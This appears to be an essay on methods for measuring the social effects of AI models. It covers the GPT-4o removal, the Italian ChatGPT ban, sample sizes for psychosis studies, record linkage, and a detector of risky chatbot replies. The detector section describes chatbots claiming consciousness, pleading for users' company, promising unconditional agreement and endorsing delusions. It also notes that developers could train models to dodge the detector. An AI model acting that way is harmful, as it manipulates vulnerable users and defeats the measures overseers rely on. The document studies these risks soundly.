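On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from its users. An overnight change for so many people looks like an ideal natural experiment. The usual method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to some daily measure before the change and checks whether the line jumps or bends afterwards:

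y = α + βt + θD + ψDt

Here y is the measure, such as the share of posts that express anxiety, and t is the number of days since the change. D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The jump is θ and the change in slope is ψ.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company altered or removed an AI that people used as a companion, including the removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these, the researchers analysed a total of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had supported the relationship.

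Users' distress at losing an old model distorts comparisons between it and its replacement. Suppose GPT-5 prevented 10 crises in its first fortnight, while the loss of GPT-4o caused 30. Researchers would see 20 more crises and might blame GPT-5's replies. To separate the two effects, they would have to follow users for many months, since grief should fade while the effect of the model's behaviour should last.

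The switch also changed several things at once. GPT-5 was more capable, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that users quickly noticed it behaved differently towards them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users for a time, as Keeman and Keeman describe, and the most attached users were probably the most likely to pay. Some of the anger had nothing to do with companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes people whose work routines had collapsed. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies the time-series method to a forum for people with AI partners, where distress over losing GPT-4o would probably be strongest.

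OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison between people who first used ChatGPT in June 2025, with GPT-4o, and those who first used it in September, with GPT-5. Neither group lost a familiar model in its first month. Students returning in September could distort the result, but OpenAI could check for this by comparing new users from the same two months of 2024, when both groups would have started with GPT-4o.

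Studying GPT-4o's release in May 2024 also avoids the problem of grief. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a public forum, the largest kind of evidence available to outsiders. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to rise almost immediately after the release. Their monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged a problem.

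Forum posts can give early warning of harm, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people were harmed. People post what seems worth posting, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated. OpenAI also opened GPT-4o to people who didn't pay, so the number of users changed along with the model.

### Bans and outages

Italy banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, over data privacy, and lifted the ban four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, before, during and after the ban. The comparison measures the effect of having access to a chatbot but doesn't measure the effect of improving it.

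Comparing two such interruptions, years apart, would provide more evidence about progress. If an outage in 2027 hurt programmers' work twice as much as the ban in 2023 did, dependence would have grown, but the comparison couldn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from people rearranging their work around them. A ban on one product also matters less now that people can switch to another, and four weeks is too short to affect careers or skills.

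### How many people a study of psychosis needs

Psychosis is so rare that ordinary trials can't detect a change in it. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with an uncertainty range of 22.0 to 31.7.

Take 25 as a round number, and suppose researchers want to detect a 20 percent rise, to 30. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the study's power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Each group then needs

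n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₂ − λ₁)²

person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for a year. The yearly risks are λ₁ and λ₂, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. With λ₁ = 0.00025 and λ₂ = 0.00030,

n = 7.84 × 0.00055 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 1.7 million.

Researchers would expect about 431 cases in one group and 517 in the other. They need this many people because the difference of 86 cases has to stand out from chance variation of about 31. The uncertainty in the true rate moves the answer to between 1.4 and 2.0 million, but the size of the rise matters far more:

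| Rise to detect | Person-years in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 million |
| 20% | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 100% | 94,000 |

Testing whether progress reduces harm takes even more people than testing whether chatbots do harm. If an old model raised the number of cases from 25 to 30 and a new one raised it only to 27.5, researchers would need about 7.2 million person-years in each group to detect the difference between the two models.

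Loneliness and test scores are much easier to study, because every participant provides a measurement. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ d² people. For a small effect of 0.1, that is about 1,600 people per group, and a university can recruit that many.

### Who has the data

No university can recruit 3.4 million people for a year, but that is less than 0.3 percent of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026. OpenAI knows which model each person used and for how long, but it would need health records to find out who later became ill. Those records often omit which model the patient had used, as they did at Vanderbilt. Payroll and tax records, which would be needed to study effects on jobs, omit it too. A large enough study therefore needs data from both companies and public authorities.

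An AI company and a health service could link records of model use to diagnoses without handing over anyone's conversations. Each would replace the names of consenting users with codes, using the same secret method. An independent body would match the codes and then delete them. Researchers would work with the dates, models, hours of use and diagnoses on a secure computer, and take away only totals.

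Researchers should compare people by which model the company gave them, ideally at random, rather than by how much they chose to use it, since illness itself may increase use. Shared accounts, false names and the months that often pass between the start of an illness and its diagnosis would make the results less reliable. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse.

Money is a smaller obstacle than access. SmarterArticles reports that OpenAI offered 5 million dollars in September 2026 for research on how AI affects teenagers, with up to 1 million per project. Spread over 3.4 million people, the largest grant would be about 29 cents per person, which could pay for analysing existing records but not for interviewing everyone.

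Researchers have started to organise. In October 2026, psychologists and civil society groups met in North Carolina and agreed on a shared research and policy plan, which the AI Psychological Research Coalition announced in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). The plan includes shared research infrastructure and coordination with industry, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). The coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", so companies may prefer to give sensitive records to a more neutral body.

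### Measuring risk instead of harm

Until someone links the records, researchers need another measure. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. These include claiming to be conscious, asking a user to stay because the chatbot needs company, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. A program that needs little computing power screens every reply and sends suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether to flag them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86 percent of the system's flags were correct, and it found 76 percent of the cases.

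In conversations from DelusionEval, a chatbot that had just shown one of these behaviours was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in the next reply. A developer could therefore look for runs of flagged replies, since a single "I'm happy for you" means little.

The system's count for ordinary conversations is less convincing. It flagged 1.5 percent of replies in a large public collection of chats, while the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent. Since the system flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, the system's rate should never be higher.

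Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft say that their flags don't show that anyone was harmed, and that researchers still have to test whether the flags predict harm. Endorsing a false belief is not one of the eight behaviours they flag, so a chatbot that never claimed to have feelings could encourage a delusion for weeks without being flagged.

A substitute measure can even improve while the real outcome gets worse, as practice scores did in the Turkish school trial. Developers could also train their models to avoid whatever the detector looks for, and the number of flags would fall whether or not users were better off. To trust the measure, researchers would have to show that reducing the flags reduces harm. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to coax a chatbot into declaring its affection.

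### Predictions that both camps accept

People who disagree about AI could also agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. In July 2025, Carlini, Kapoor and a co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two teams, listed points on which they agreed.

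Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 models might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. Neither would be very surprised if models still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So neither outcome would favor either camp. They disagree about how far benchmark scores are from practical usefulness, and about whether automating AI research would lead to explosive progress or stall for lack of real-world data.

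One of the joint predictions already looks wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but if mathematics counts as science, AI made such a discovery independently in 2026. A forecast can be wrong even when both camps agree on it.

The two groups said they were working on metrics that would show early which future was coming. According to a commenter under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is a real commitment, but people could still disagree about whether an assistant "worked". A test anyone could check would be whether an assistant books 95 out of 100 trips correctly on ordinary websites.

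The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", invited the public in January 2026 to forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. Only public opinion is clearly a social effect. Expert panels have also asked mostly about capability.

Panels could instead ask each forecaster to predict the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2028 twice, once assuming models reach a stated level by then and once assuming they don't. The camps disagree about the difference between the two numbers. Only one of the conditions will come true, so panels could score only one of each forecaster's two predictions. But with enough such questions, people who expect progress to have large effects would do visibly better or worse than people who expect small ones.

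### Results that should change people's minds

The dates below assume that researchers begin in 2027. The mental health date also assumes that companies and health services agree to link their records. Without those linked records, researchers may never have an answer. The thresholds are judgments, and their exact values matter less than whether both sides accept them beforehand.

| | Should raise concern | Should lower concern | Known by |
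|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The 19 percent employment gap for young Americans in exposed occupations passes 30 percent and spreads to experienced workers, mainly at firms with the strongest models | The gap stays below 20 percent while models keep improving, and employers with stronger models hire as many beginners as others | End of 2028 |
| Persuasion | In a real campaign, unpaid voters talk to chatbots at length, and newer models change more votes than older ones | Few voters take part, or newer models change no more votes than older ones | Early 2029, after the US presidential election |
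| Mental health | People who received a newer model at random have at least 20 percent more first psychotic episodes than people who kept an older one | They have no more episodes, or fewer, in a study large enough to detect a 20 percent rise | End of 2029 |
| Thinking | After a school year, students with a newer model do worse on a test without AI than students with an older one | They do as well or better, including on a second test months later | End of 2028 |
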